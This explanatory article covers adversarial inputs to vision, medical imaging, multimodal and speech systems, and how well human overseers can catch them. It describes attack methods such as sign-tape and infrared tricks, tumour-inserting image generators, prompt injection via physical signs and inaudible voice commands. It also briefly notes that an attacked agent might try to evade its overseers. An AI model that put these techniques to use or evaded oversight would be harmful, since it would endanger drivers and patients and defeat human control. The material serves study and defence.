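# Human override of AI systems misled by adversarial inputs

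## What it means for an AI system to be misled silently

An adversarial input is an image, sound or other content designed to make an AI system give a wrong output or take a wrong action. The system often shows no sign of the error, so engineers and lawmakers rely on human override, in which a person catches the error and steps in, such as when a driver brakes, a doctor rejects a diagnosis or an operator presses a stop button.

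In February 2020 the security firm McAfee published a test of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cruise control took speed limits from a Mobileye camera. The researchers put a two-inch strip of black electrical tape on a 35 mph sign, slightly lengthening the middle bar of the "3". The camera read the sign as 85. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph. According to The Next Web's *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape stuck on road* (2020), the cruise control accelerated towards the false limit until the driver braked.

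McAfee's researchers wrote, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the sign would fool a human into reading 85 as well. If the second claim is right, a driver would have no reason to brake when the car speeds up, whereas a driver who misses the tape but still reads 35 would. Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, as CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* notes, and later Mobileye versions resisted this trick in preliminary tests, but the underlying weakness is general.

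### How a small change moves a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "35 mph", "85 mph" or "stop". Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the program sorts its training examples correctly. The weights divide the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. An attacker has to move an input across a boundary to change the output, and the change to the input has to be small to escape notice.

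Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this in a form that is still standard. Let x be the original input, a list of n numbers such as pixel values. The attacker adds a perturbation η under a limit on its size:

x′ = x + η, where |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Suppose an attacker can change each input value by at most ε, and the classifier is linear, so it multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. If x is the original input, η is the attacker's change to it and w is the set of weights, the new total is w·x + w·η. The attacker raises the total most by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The total then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The effect therefore grows with n even though ε stays fixed.

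A classifier with seven inputs is enough to show how a system can be misled silently. Its weights are (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1) and its input is (1, 2, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1). The weighted sum is −2, which the usual logistic function turns into a probability of 12% for class A. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 to 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) illustrates the effect with the same two percentages.

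A step of 0.5 is large next to inputs of 1 or 2, but the steps can be tiny in a photograph because their effects add up over many values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Suppose the weights all have size 0.01 and the attacker moves each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by about 5.9, for example from −3 (a probability of about 5%) to 2.9 (about 95%). Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because its effects mostly cancel. A system can therefore work well despite rain and grain on the lens and still fail against a change that nobody can see.

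The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for a linear classifier, a small perturbation is enough to change the answer when |w·x| is much smaller than the length of the weight vector, which means the input lies close to the boundary. To be adversarial, the perturbation must also leave the true class unchanged, since the classifier would be right to change its answer if the altered "3" were no longer a 3.

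Deep networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat one as roughly linear around a given input. Goodfellow and colleagues compute how the network's training error would change with each input value and set η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ), where J is that error. This method needs little computation, and they took its success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Two later papers cast doubt on that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption and found that the original and adversarial inputs lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. The arithmetic above therefore shows how a large number of small changes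 can add up, but does not settle why deep networks fail.

A rival account starts from what the networks learn. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Andrew Ilyas, then a doctoral student at MIT, distinguished robust features from non-robust ones. A dog's floppy ear is robust because it remains recognizable after small changes to the pixels. Non-robust features are faint textures and details that help predict the class but that a slight change can erase or imitate. People either don't perceive them or ignore them. If this account is right, the best reason to have a person check the machine is that the person relies on different evidence, so the same small change is unlikely to mislead both.

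### The kinds of adversarial input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that changes the system's output and is often hard for people to notice. In the best-known early case, from 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google changed pixels across a photograph of a yellow school bus until a network labelled it an ostrich.

An attacker can also perturb a camera's input by altering the physical scene. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, altered a real stop sign with near-infrared light, which many cameras detect but people cannot see. In indoor daytime tests at 5 to 20 metres, one widely used image classifier misread at least 99.7% of the video frames, and another misread between 41% and 100%, depending on distance and pattern. With the light off, both classifiers read every frame correctly. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in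 *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, report success rates of up to 100% with a different infrared method, in trials that included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. Both attacks need a camera without an infrared filter, and Kühr and colleagues tested research models, not a commercial car.

An adversarial patch is a visible printed or displayed pattern that misleads a vision system when it comes into view. In attacks on traffic sign recognition, it may be a sticker that stops the system from detecting a sign, or a poster that makes it detect a sign that is not there. Laboratory success rates for these attacks are poor predictors of results on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reproduced three published sticker attacks and drove four recent commercial car models past them. The attacks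 failed in every run for 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They worked in all three runs for the other two, both against stop-sign detection in the same car model. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when transferring their attacks to unfamiliar systems.

One likely reason is that some cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign on record after the researchers had hidden it for a full minute, and cleared it only when they drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch must work at every moment when the camera might detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it.

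A hidden voice command is a sound that a speech system acts on as a command, but that people hear as noise or as something harmless, or don't hear at all.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants written instructions in content that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The content is usually a web page or an e-mail, but it can be a physical object. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put misleading signs in view of drones and vehicles steered by models that interpret both images and text. Bystanders can read such a sign but may not realise that the machine will treat it as an instruction.

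### When the failure is silent

A silent failure is an error that the system does not reveal through a warning, lower confidence or an obvious change in behaviour. Confidence is the signal engineers most often hope to use to detect such errors, but an early study by Goodfellow and colleagues found it misleading. One of their networks for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on such images cut the error rate to 17.9%, but its confidence in the remaining errors still averaged 81.4%.

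Part of the cause is the softmax layer, the last stage of most classifiers, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to 100% even when the input belongs to none of the classes. Nicolas Papernot, a research scientist at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that this layer gives a model no way to refuse a prediction.

The dashboard may be no better than the confidence score at alerting the driver to an error. When a patch hides a stop sign from the car, the display stays blank, as it would on a road without one. For speed limits, Wang and colleagues found that the cars they tested showed the new limit only when the vehicle was halfway past the sign, so a driver could compare the car's reading with their own only at the last moment or later.

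A car can detect and report some errors, such as the loss of its whole vision system when an attacker floods a camera with light. The infrared attacks, by contrast, change how the system reads one sign and leave the rest of the picture working. When a system recognises that it is uncertain, it can also hand the case to a person, a step known as deferral.

A classifier that misreads a sun-bleached sign may fail as silently as one under attack, but nobody chose the time and place. An attacker can repeat what works and choose the circumstances in which a person is least likely to step in. Kühr and colleagues built their light source so that an attacker could switch it on only for selected vehicles. Once it is off, the next driver sees a normal sign. A system's accuracy on ordinary data and a supervisor's record of catching ordinary faults are therefore poor guides to how either will perform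 under attack.

Silent failure is also distinct from deception by the system. A car that reads a 35 speed limit as 85 is not hiding an aim from the driver, and its outputs match its mistaken reading. Questioning such a system about its intentions, or searching its records for concealment, would find nothing. This distinction can be less clear with AI agents. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that a sufficiently powerful agent could itself try to evade its overseers after a successful attack.

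### What a person can do about it

Override means a human act that stops the system, vetoes or corrects its output, or takes control from it. Stopping is the least selective option and suits machines that are safe at rest, such as a factory robot with a stop button. A veto blocks one proposed action and leaves the system running. A correction replaces the output, as when a radiologist changes "benign" to "malignant". Taking control is the hardest for the person, who has to end the error and also do the task by hand.

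Which of these is possible depends on the person's role. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches and may intervene, but the system acts without waiting for approval. When people are out of the loop, no one watches while the system acts. In practice, a person in the loop blocks an action by doing nothing, whereas a person on the loop has to intervene to stop it. The driver in the McAfee test was on the loop, since the cruise control accelerated without first requiring approval.

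### Five conditions and their product

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, give the simplest case for human override, which is that an adversarial traffic sign will have dramatic consequences only if the driver does not take control promptly enough. To take control in time, the driver needs a perceptible indication of the error, must notice it and judge it correctly, and must have enough time left to give a command that works.

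Vadillo and colleagues compare the model's output, the human's own classification and the truth. In a standard adversarial attack, the human is right and the model is wrong. To notice the error, a driver who reads "stop" must also find out, from the display or the car's behaviour, that the car has read something else. This is possible even when the attack is invisible, because infrared light leaves the driver's own view of the sign intact and the driver can see that the car fails to slow down. If human and model make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to notice. Vadillo and colleagues describe an attack that aims at this outcome, in which a doctor has misread a scan that the model reads correctly, and the attacker alters the scan so that the model confirms the doctor's error.

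Since all five conditions must hold, the chance of rescue is a product. Write S for the sign, A for attention, J for judgement, T for time and C for the command:

P(rescue) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(J | S, A) × P(T | S, A, J) × P(C | S, A, J, T)

Each factor is the probability that a condition holds given that the ones before it do. If every factor is 90%, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so roughly four attacks in ten get through even though no single factor looks low. To reach 90% overall, each factor would need to be about 98%. A single low factor limits the whole product. If attention is 20% and everything else is 90%, the chance of rescue is 13%, and raising the other four to 100% would increase it only to 20%. These figures are hypothetical and only illustrate how the factors combine.

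The conditions affect one another, so the probabilities have to be conditional. In the Tesla case, the acceleration was a better sign of the attack than the tape, but it came later and left less time to respond. If an experiment warns participants of an attack before measuring their judgement, the probability it measures may not apply to a bored driver on a motorway. Adding a second overseer also doesn't necessarily provide a second chance to catch an attack. Two people who each succeed 59% of the time would together catch about 83% of attacks if their failures were independent, but neither can notice an attack that leaves no perceptible sign.

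### Comparison with the four requirements of effective oversight

The most widely used account of what an overseer needs comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they hold that a person is effective in overseeing a system if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects; a stop button that malfunctions gives only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and the action that would avert it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, including the ability to stay focused on the task. Fitting intentions are a desire to reduce the risk.

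| Condition for override | Nearest requirement in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Perceptible sign | Epistemic access |
| Attention | Self-control, and through it epistemic access |
| Judgement | Epistemic access |
| Time | No separate requirement; time pressure weakens epistemic access and causal power |
| Working command | Causal power |
| No counterpart | Fitting intentions |

Sterz and colleagues describe a person in a role and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on the context, while the five conditions follow a single attack from beginning to end. The five conditions therefore list time separately, because an overseer may be well trained, alert and equipped with a good stop button but have only two seconds for a task that needs five. They also separate the sign from the judgement, because training can improve a person's judgement without making an invisible sign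 visible.

The five conditions include no counterpart to fitting intentions because they assume a person who wants to prevent the harm. That assumption is safe for a driver in a speeding car but less so in an office, where Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. Ditz and colleagues treat the overseer as a target whom an attacker might bribe or coerce. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four requirements to interface design, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Where such motives are present, the product needs a sixth factor for intentions.

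Sterz and colleagues also conclude that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so someone who lacks any of them is not responsible, whatever their job title. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a meaningful choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

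## What people can see when a vision system is fooled

A person watching a vision system may notice two signs of an attack. One is tampering with the input, such as tape on a road sign. The other is a mismatch between input and output, such as a sign that reads 35 and a display that reads 85. The mismatch can be plainly visible even when the tampering is hidden.

In one example, a network labelled an altered photograph of a school bus an ostrich. The alteration was too small for people to see, but the photograph still looked like a bus, so anyone who saw it together with the label would have known that the label was wrong.

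To also hide the mismatch between the picture and the network's answer, an attacker has to change what a person sees in the picture. With an ordinary photograph, this largely defeats the purpose, because the network's new answer would then be correct. But the correct diagnosis for a medical scan depends on the patient's body, not on the picture, so an attacker can mislead both the radiologist and the machine by adding a tumour to a healthy woman's scan.

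| Altered input | Tampering | Mismatch with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with faint noise | Hard to see | Plain to anyone who sees both photograph and output |
| Photograph with a conspicuous patch | Easy to see | Plain to anyone who sees both photograph and output |
| Scan with a tumour added or removed | Sometimes visible to an expert | Absent, because the scan supports the wrong output |

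A mismatch between input and output helps only a person who sees both and can interpret the input unaided. An agent, for instance, may click on a screenshot without describing it, which leaves the person no description to compare with the image. In medicine, people usually look at the image. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that faint noise may be easy for an expert to catch, because the machine's wrong diagnosis will not match what the expert sees.

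The mismatches can be frequent. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) changed each pixel of their mammograms by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1/255 of the range. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 23.9%. They tested no human readers. The argument that a radiologist would catch these errors depends on the radiologist reading each image independently, but some follow a wrong AI suggestion.

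### How often people notice the tampering

Adversarial noise is sometimes visible. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a network that is hard to fool.

Some newer attacks are much harder to see. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants viewed images in which the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. They identified only 30% of the images from one attack and 32% of those from its successor as altered. Overseers who did no better would miss about two-thirds of these attacks if visible tampering were the only sign.

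Even patches can be hard to see. *IAP* (2025) showed 28 people pairs of images, each an attacked image and its clean original, and asked which was adversarial, allowing "both" and "neither" as answers. Participants picked out 94.5% of ordinary patches but only 4.2% of those designed to blend in. All 28 had a background in machine learning, and 82% already knew about adversarial examples. They also knew they were looking for attacks and had a clean copy for comparison, which a supervisor at work would normally lack.

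### Whether the noise misleads people too

A person can notice that a vision system has misread an image only if they still see the image correctly themselves. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an early test in which 349 online participants classified altered handwritten digits correctly about 90% of the time as long as the distortion stayed below 14.29%. Above that threshold, their accuracy dropped to 71%, which suggests that people are less likely to notice the system's error when an attacker makes large changes.

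In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues asked whether noise built to fool networks could also fool people. They optimised the noise against ten image classifiers, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the human eye does. They let the noise change pixels by 32 levels, enough for people to notice on the screen. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

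The main control was the same noise turned upside down, which is equally strong but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks not used to make the noise, the upright version succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers. People also made more mistakes with the upright noise than with the upside-down noise. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes.

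In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, participants might see an aeroplane with noise that pushed networks towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the class the attacker had targeted more often than chance, so the noise does more than make the image harder to recognise.

The short exposure was essential to the design. Elsayed and colleagues explain that it limits the brain's use of feedback between its visual areas, which makes human vision work more like the networks under attack. They also chose noise that they judged would not change what a person with unlimited time sees. They based this judgement mainly on inspecting the images, along with a survey of 13 participants about one image.

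In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave participants a cat-or-dog test with no time limit. Participants named the right animal in 86.5% of the adversarial images and 91.1% of the images with upside-down noise. Strong, visible noise therefore lowered their accuracy by a few percentage points, possibly because it covered useful parts of the picture.

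The same researchers then looked for weaker effects in three experiments with about 390 people each. Participants viewed two altered versions of one picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, they might be asked which of two nearly identical photographs of an omelette looked more like a cat. The noise changed pixels by between 2 and 16 levels. At 2 levels, participants chose the version altered towards the given class on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the noise chose it on 85.3% of trials. Averaged over all noise levels, people's bias in that experiment was between 5 and 7 percentage points.

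The noise influenced these participants' choices only when the question gave them no sensible basis for choosing, and they did not mistake omelettes for cats. When participants classified single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. An overseer with time to look can therefore still see that the model's label does not match the image.

Other researchers have tested whether people can tell how a machine has classified an adversarial image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people and five sets of adversarial images. They told most participants that a machine had given surprising answers to these pictures and asked them to guess the answers. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant responded.

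In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel, and chose between the machine's label and a random one. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When participants had to choose from all 48 labels at once, which was harder, 88% of them still matched the machine more often than chance. In another experiment, participants saw digits from the 2015 study and had to identify which wrong digit the machine had reported for each, and 89% of them were right more often than chance.

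*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a reply from 2020, disputes how much this shows. It describes the agreement between people and machines as weak and highly variable, and attributes the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Controlling for the choice of images and answer options reduced agreement to near chance. Zhou and Firestone had themselves doubted that anyone could guess the machine's answer when an attack spreads tiny changes over every pixel, as in a well-known picture of a panda that a network took for a gibbon.

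Human override depends only partly on this dispute, because a person can reject the label "gibbon" just by recognising a panda. Guessing the machine's answer would help mainly when the output is hidden or has not yet appeared. Zhou and Firestone give the example of a person who sees odd marks on a speed limit sign, which a machine could plausibly misread in only a few ways. But their participants, unlike a driver, knew beforehand that the machine had erred.

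### Mammograms with the diagnosis changed

Using mammograms, Zhou and colleagues tested an attack that removes the mismatch. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer, and trained a program to separate cancerous images from the rest. They then trained two image generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and one to remove it from cancerous ones. Both were generative adversarial networks, so called because one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones.

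The altered images fooled the program in 251 of the 363 cases that it had first classified correctly (69.1%). The program called 42 of 44 images healthy after the generator had removed the cancer (95.5%), and 209 of 319 images cancerous after the generator had added one (65.5%). Hiding a cancer is the more dangerous attack, and it worked more often than adding one, although the sample was small. The program was only modestly accurate on real cancers, recognising 59.5% of those in the test set.

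The researchers then asked five breast imaging specialists to judge whether mammograms were real. The specialists first studied 100 images they knew were real, then judged another 100 without knowing that these were real too. Next, they judged 436 images, half of them altered, and could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure".

Each reader then trained by looking through 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, with no further explanation. Afterwards the readers judged 440 new images, again half of them altered.

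| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Altered images caught before training | Altered images caught after training | Real images accepted before training | Real images accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the readers caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images, with an average of 46%. The average rose to 49% after training, but the change varied widely between readers. Reader 2 caught 14 percentage points more of the altered images but also rejected 16 points more of the real ones, which suggests that she had become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. Reader 3 caught more altered images while rejecting few additional real ones. Reader 5, the least experienced, ended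 up rejecting real images more often than altered ones.

Neither experience nor time spent explains who did well. The best reader had seven years of experience and spent 51 minutes on the first mixed set, about seven seconds an image. Reader 5 spent 136 minutes on the same images and did worst overall. A better course might help more, since this one left the readers to work out for themselves what the difference images meant.

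The study's generators changed the part of the image on which the diagnosis depends, rather than adding invisible noise, so a radiologist who read the altered scan correctly could reach the same wrong diagnosis as the program. The readers had to find traces of tampering, not make a diagnosis. The figures of 29% to 71% therefore don't measure how often a radiologist would notice that a program had misread a scan whose content was intact.

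These results also do not carry over directly to a clinic. A radiologist there can consult earlier scans and the patient's notes, which may expose an altered image that looks convincing by itself. But nobody in a clinic asks whether each scan is genuine, and altered scans would be rare. Suppose one scan in 1,000 is altered and a radiologist performs like Reader 4 before training, who caught 71% of altered images and wrongly rejected 6% of real ones. Out of every 1,000 scans, she would reject about 60 real ones and have a 71% chance of catching the altered one. Only about one in 85 of her rejections would be right, and hospital staff who followed up on all of them might soon start ignoring them.

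### Synthetic chest radiographs

Radiologists did no better with newer images from commercial generators. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 320 real chest radiographs showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. They gave the findings from the original reports to two general-purpose image models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Each model made one image from the text alone and another by adding the disease to a real, normal radiograph of a different patient.

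These synthetic images were not built to fool a diagnostic model, so the study measures only whether people can recognise an artificial scan. Four radiologists, with between 4 and 20 years of experience, judged the images one at a time without knowing how many were synthetic. They caught 45.0% of the synthetic images and accepted 92.4% of the real ones. They caught 56.1% of the images made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real radiograph, and 30.2% of the radiograph-based images made by gpt-image-2.

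The overall rate is close to the 46% average in the mammogram study, but this may be a coincidence because the readers, body parts and methods of making the images all differ. It is clearer that an attacker now needs less. In 2021 the researchers had to train their own generators on thousands of hospital images, while in 2026 a written prompt and one normal radiograph were enough to produce a picture that most readers accepted. The 2026 study did not show that such a picture would also fool a diagnostic program.

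Readers did much better when they could compare a synthetic image with a real one. The researchers took the radiograph-based images that each reader had missed, placed them beside a real radiograph of the same disease, and asked which of the two was synthetic. Readers identified 79.1% of the images from gpt-image-2 and 84.4% of those from the Gemini model, where guessing would give 50%. Individual rates ranged from 61.3% to 98.4%. The images had contained evidence of tampering, but readers needed a real radiograph beside them to see it. Comparison is not always enough, though, as the participants who missed nearly all the well-hidden patches had the clean original in front of them.

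A second reader may also help, because the radiologists often disagreed about which of the radiograph-based images were synthetic. If four readers each caught 34% of the synthetic images and their errors were independent, at least one of them would catch about 81%. At least one would also reject 27% of the real images, compared with 7.6% for each reader alone. The readers' judgements overlapped somewhat, so the real gain would be smaller. Wang and colleagues conclude that visual inspection is unlikely to be an adequate safeguard on its own and recommend digital signatures and logs of image transfers. They also caution that 80% of the images in their study were synthetic, far more than any clinic would see.

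### Whether current models are still fooled

Multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, still have this problem. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested attacks on three commercial models with 100 pairs of images. In each pair, they altered one image by at most 16 levels per colour value to make the model describe it as if it were the other. One version of the attack did not query the model under test, while the other used that model's answers as a guide.

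| Model | Misled, attack without queries | Misled, attack with queries | All three target keywords in the description, attack without queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 85% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% | 10% |

The success rates depend on a lenient definition. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted an attack as successful if the model's description of the altered picture had a similarity score of at least 0.3 with its description of the target picture. When they assigned three keywords to each target, far fewer descriptions contained all three. Human raters agreed with the automatic score in 93.7% of a sample of 300, so the attacks did mislead the models, but the descriptions often matched the target only in part. All three models have newer successors.

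Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still misled in 60% of cases with extended thinking switched on, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was misled in 81%. In *Pushing the Frontier*, some of o3's responses to a similar attack contain a possible warning. In one, the model called the image "glitchy". In another, it zoomed in and marked the central area as uncertain, but its final answer stayed close to the attacker's target. Only a user who reads the reasoning could notice these warnings.

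It is hard to tell whether models are becoming more robust, because attacks improve too. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites 2023 results in which Dong and colleagues misled Google's Bard in 22% of cases, Bing Chat in 26%, GPT-4V in 45% and ERNIE Bot in 86%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repeated that team's attack on the three newer models and succeeded in only 4% to 7% of cases, though they used their own definition of success. Resistance to known attacks does not reliably predict resistance to new ones. Two later attacks misled GPT-5 in more than 90% of cases but Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 9% and 20%, and the new method then raised the figure for Claude to 64%.

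Smaller open models differ just as widely. In tests reported by *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attackers got the output they wanted from Granite-Vision-3.2-2B in more than 45% of cases with larger perturbations, and from Phi-3.5-Vision in about 2%. Training can also help. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained together with attack-resistant image encoders answered questions about attacked images 11.7% more accurately, on average, than models that had such encoders added without joint training.

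With a perturbation of 16 levels, participants in one study flagged fewer than a third of the altered images, and participants in another still classified most such images correctly. An overseer's best chance of catching an attack is therefore to compare the picture with the model's description. This would often be easy in the published tests, because the researchers paired pictures at random. One attack made a model describe a scene with a duck as a rusty metal object half under water, which anyone who saw the picture would reject. An attacker with a purpose would choose a more plausible error, such as a different dose on a label or a different number on a meter, which an overseer would catch only by reading the same detail themselves.

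## What people can hear when a speech system is fooled

A speech system's input is harder for a person to check than a vision system's, because a sound is over in seconds while a picture remains available for a second look. *Disappeared Command* (2022), which describes an attack that hides spoken instructions under other sounds, reports that listeners could easily guess the hidden words after hearing a recording several times. However, the owner of a device under attack usually hears the sound only once.

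Someone talking to a smart speaker also rarely sees a transcript, so they usually cannot compare the words the device recognised with what they said. A microphone can respond to sounds that people cannot hear, much as the cameras in the stop-sign attacks responded to infrared light.

As with pictures, a person may notice the tampering itself, which in speech is a strange noise, or a mismatch between what they asked for and what the device does. An inaudible command still creates this mismatch, but the user can notice it only if the device gives some feedback.

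### Garbled commands

Early hidden voice commands were audible but hard to understand. A speech recogniser reduces sound to a small set of features. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) rebuilt spoken commands from such features, which kept much of the information the recogniser uses but removed much of what helps people follow speech. They played three commands to two smartphones about three metres away, with background noise, and asked online workers to transcribe the same commands.

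| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | Listeners, normal | Listeners, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Listeners understood 81% of the normal commands and 41% of the garbled ones, but the second figure drops to 24% without "Call 911". The researchers had thought their garbled version of that phrase was unintelligible, and they suggest that listeners may have understood it because it is familiar to Americans. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) notes that people are probably also better at understanding a masked command when they know it is coming.

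A second attack used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. When people transcribed the commands it produced, only one of 377 transcriptions matched the command's meaning, compared with 74% for ordinary speech. Sphinx recognised one of these commands in 82 of 100 plays from a loudspeaker half a metre away in a quiet room. The researchers then placed a garbled phrase between two spoken ones and asked people to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to transcribe the middle part, so most listeners apparently did not take it for speech.

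The test conditions helped the listeners, who could replay the audio, earned a bonus for correct answers and, in the main study, knew that the recordings might be distorted. But people can be suspicious of a command without understanding it. The garbled commands reached the phones at about 88 decibels, 15 above the background noise, so anyone in the room would have heard something. Carlini and colleagues measured whether people understood the sound, not whether they would have checked what their phone had done.

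Later work made audible commands more practical. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) describes attacks that exploit people's difficulty understanding speech amid certain kinds of noise. The commands are within the range of human hearing, so a device cannot remove them by filtering out ultrasound.

### Ultrasonic commands

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made voice commands inaudible by shifting them to frequencies above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. The attack relied on a flaw in microphones to shift them back.

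An ideal microphone would produce an electrical signal proportional to the sound that reaches it. A real one adds a small distortion, which the researchers model as

output = A × input + B × input²

where A and B are constants of the microphone. Suppose the input contains tones at 23, 25 and 27 kHz, all of them inaudible. Squaring it multiplies each tone by the others, which creates new tones at the sums and differences of their frequencies. One difference is 25 − 23 = 2 kHz, well within the range of speech. The device then filters out the ultrasound as its designers intended, but the 2 kHz tone is already in the signal and passes through. With a whole voice in place of a single tone, the recogniser receives a spoken command that nobody in the room has heard.

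Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa. They started a video call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. However, the attack has a maximum range of about 175 cm, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), which also notes that ultrasonic attacks need special transmitters. Detectors have improved, and *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes one that recognises inaudible commands with 99% accuracy.

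People can't hear ultrasound, so they can notice an ultrasonic attack only from the device's screen, spoken reply or behaviour. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the first two harder to notice by dimming the screen and lowering the volume.

### Commands masked by louder sounds

A third kind of attack uses auditory masking to hide a command in audio that people can hear, such as speech or music. A loud sound raises the level that quieter sounds at nearby frequencies must reach before a person can hear them.

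Suppose part of a voice has a frequency of 1,000 Hz and a level of 70 decibels, and raises the hearing threshold at 1,150 Hz from 5 to 45 decibels. An added 40-decibel tone at 1,150 Hz would be obvious in a silent room, but the voice hides it. The microphone still picks it up, at a thousandth of the power of the masking sound. When the speaker pauses, the threshold falls back to 5 decibels and the tone becomes audible. These figures are illustrative, but because the threshold changes with the voice, an attacker has to recalculate it continually.

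In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used hearing thresholds to limit their changes to recordings. In one example, the recogniser transcribed a sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

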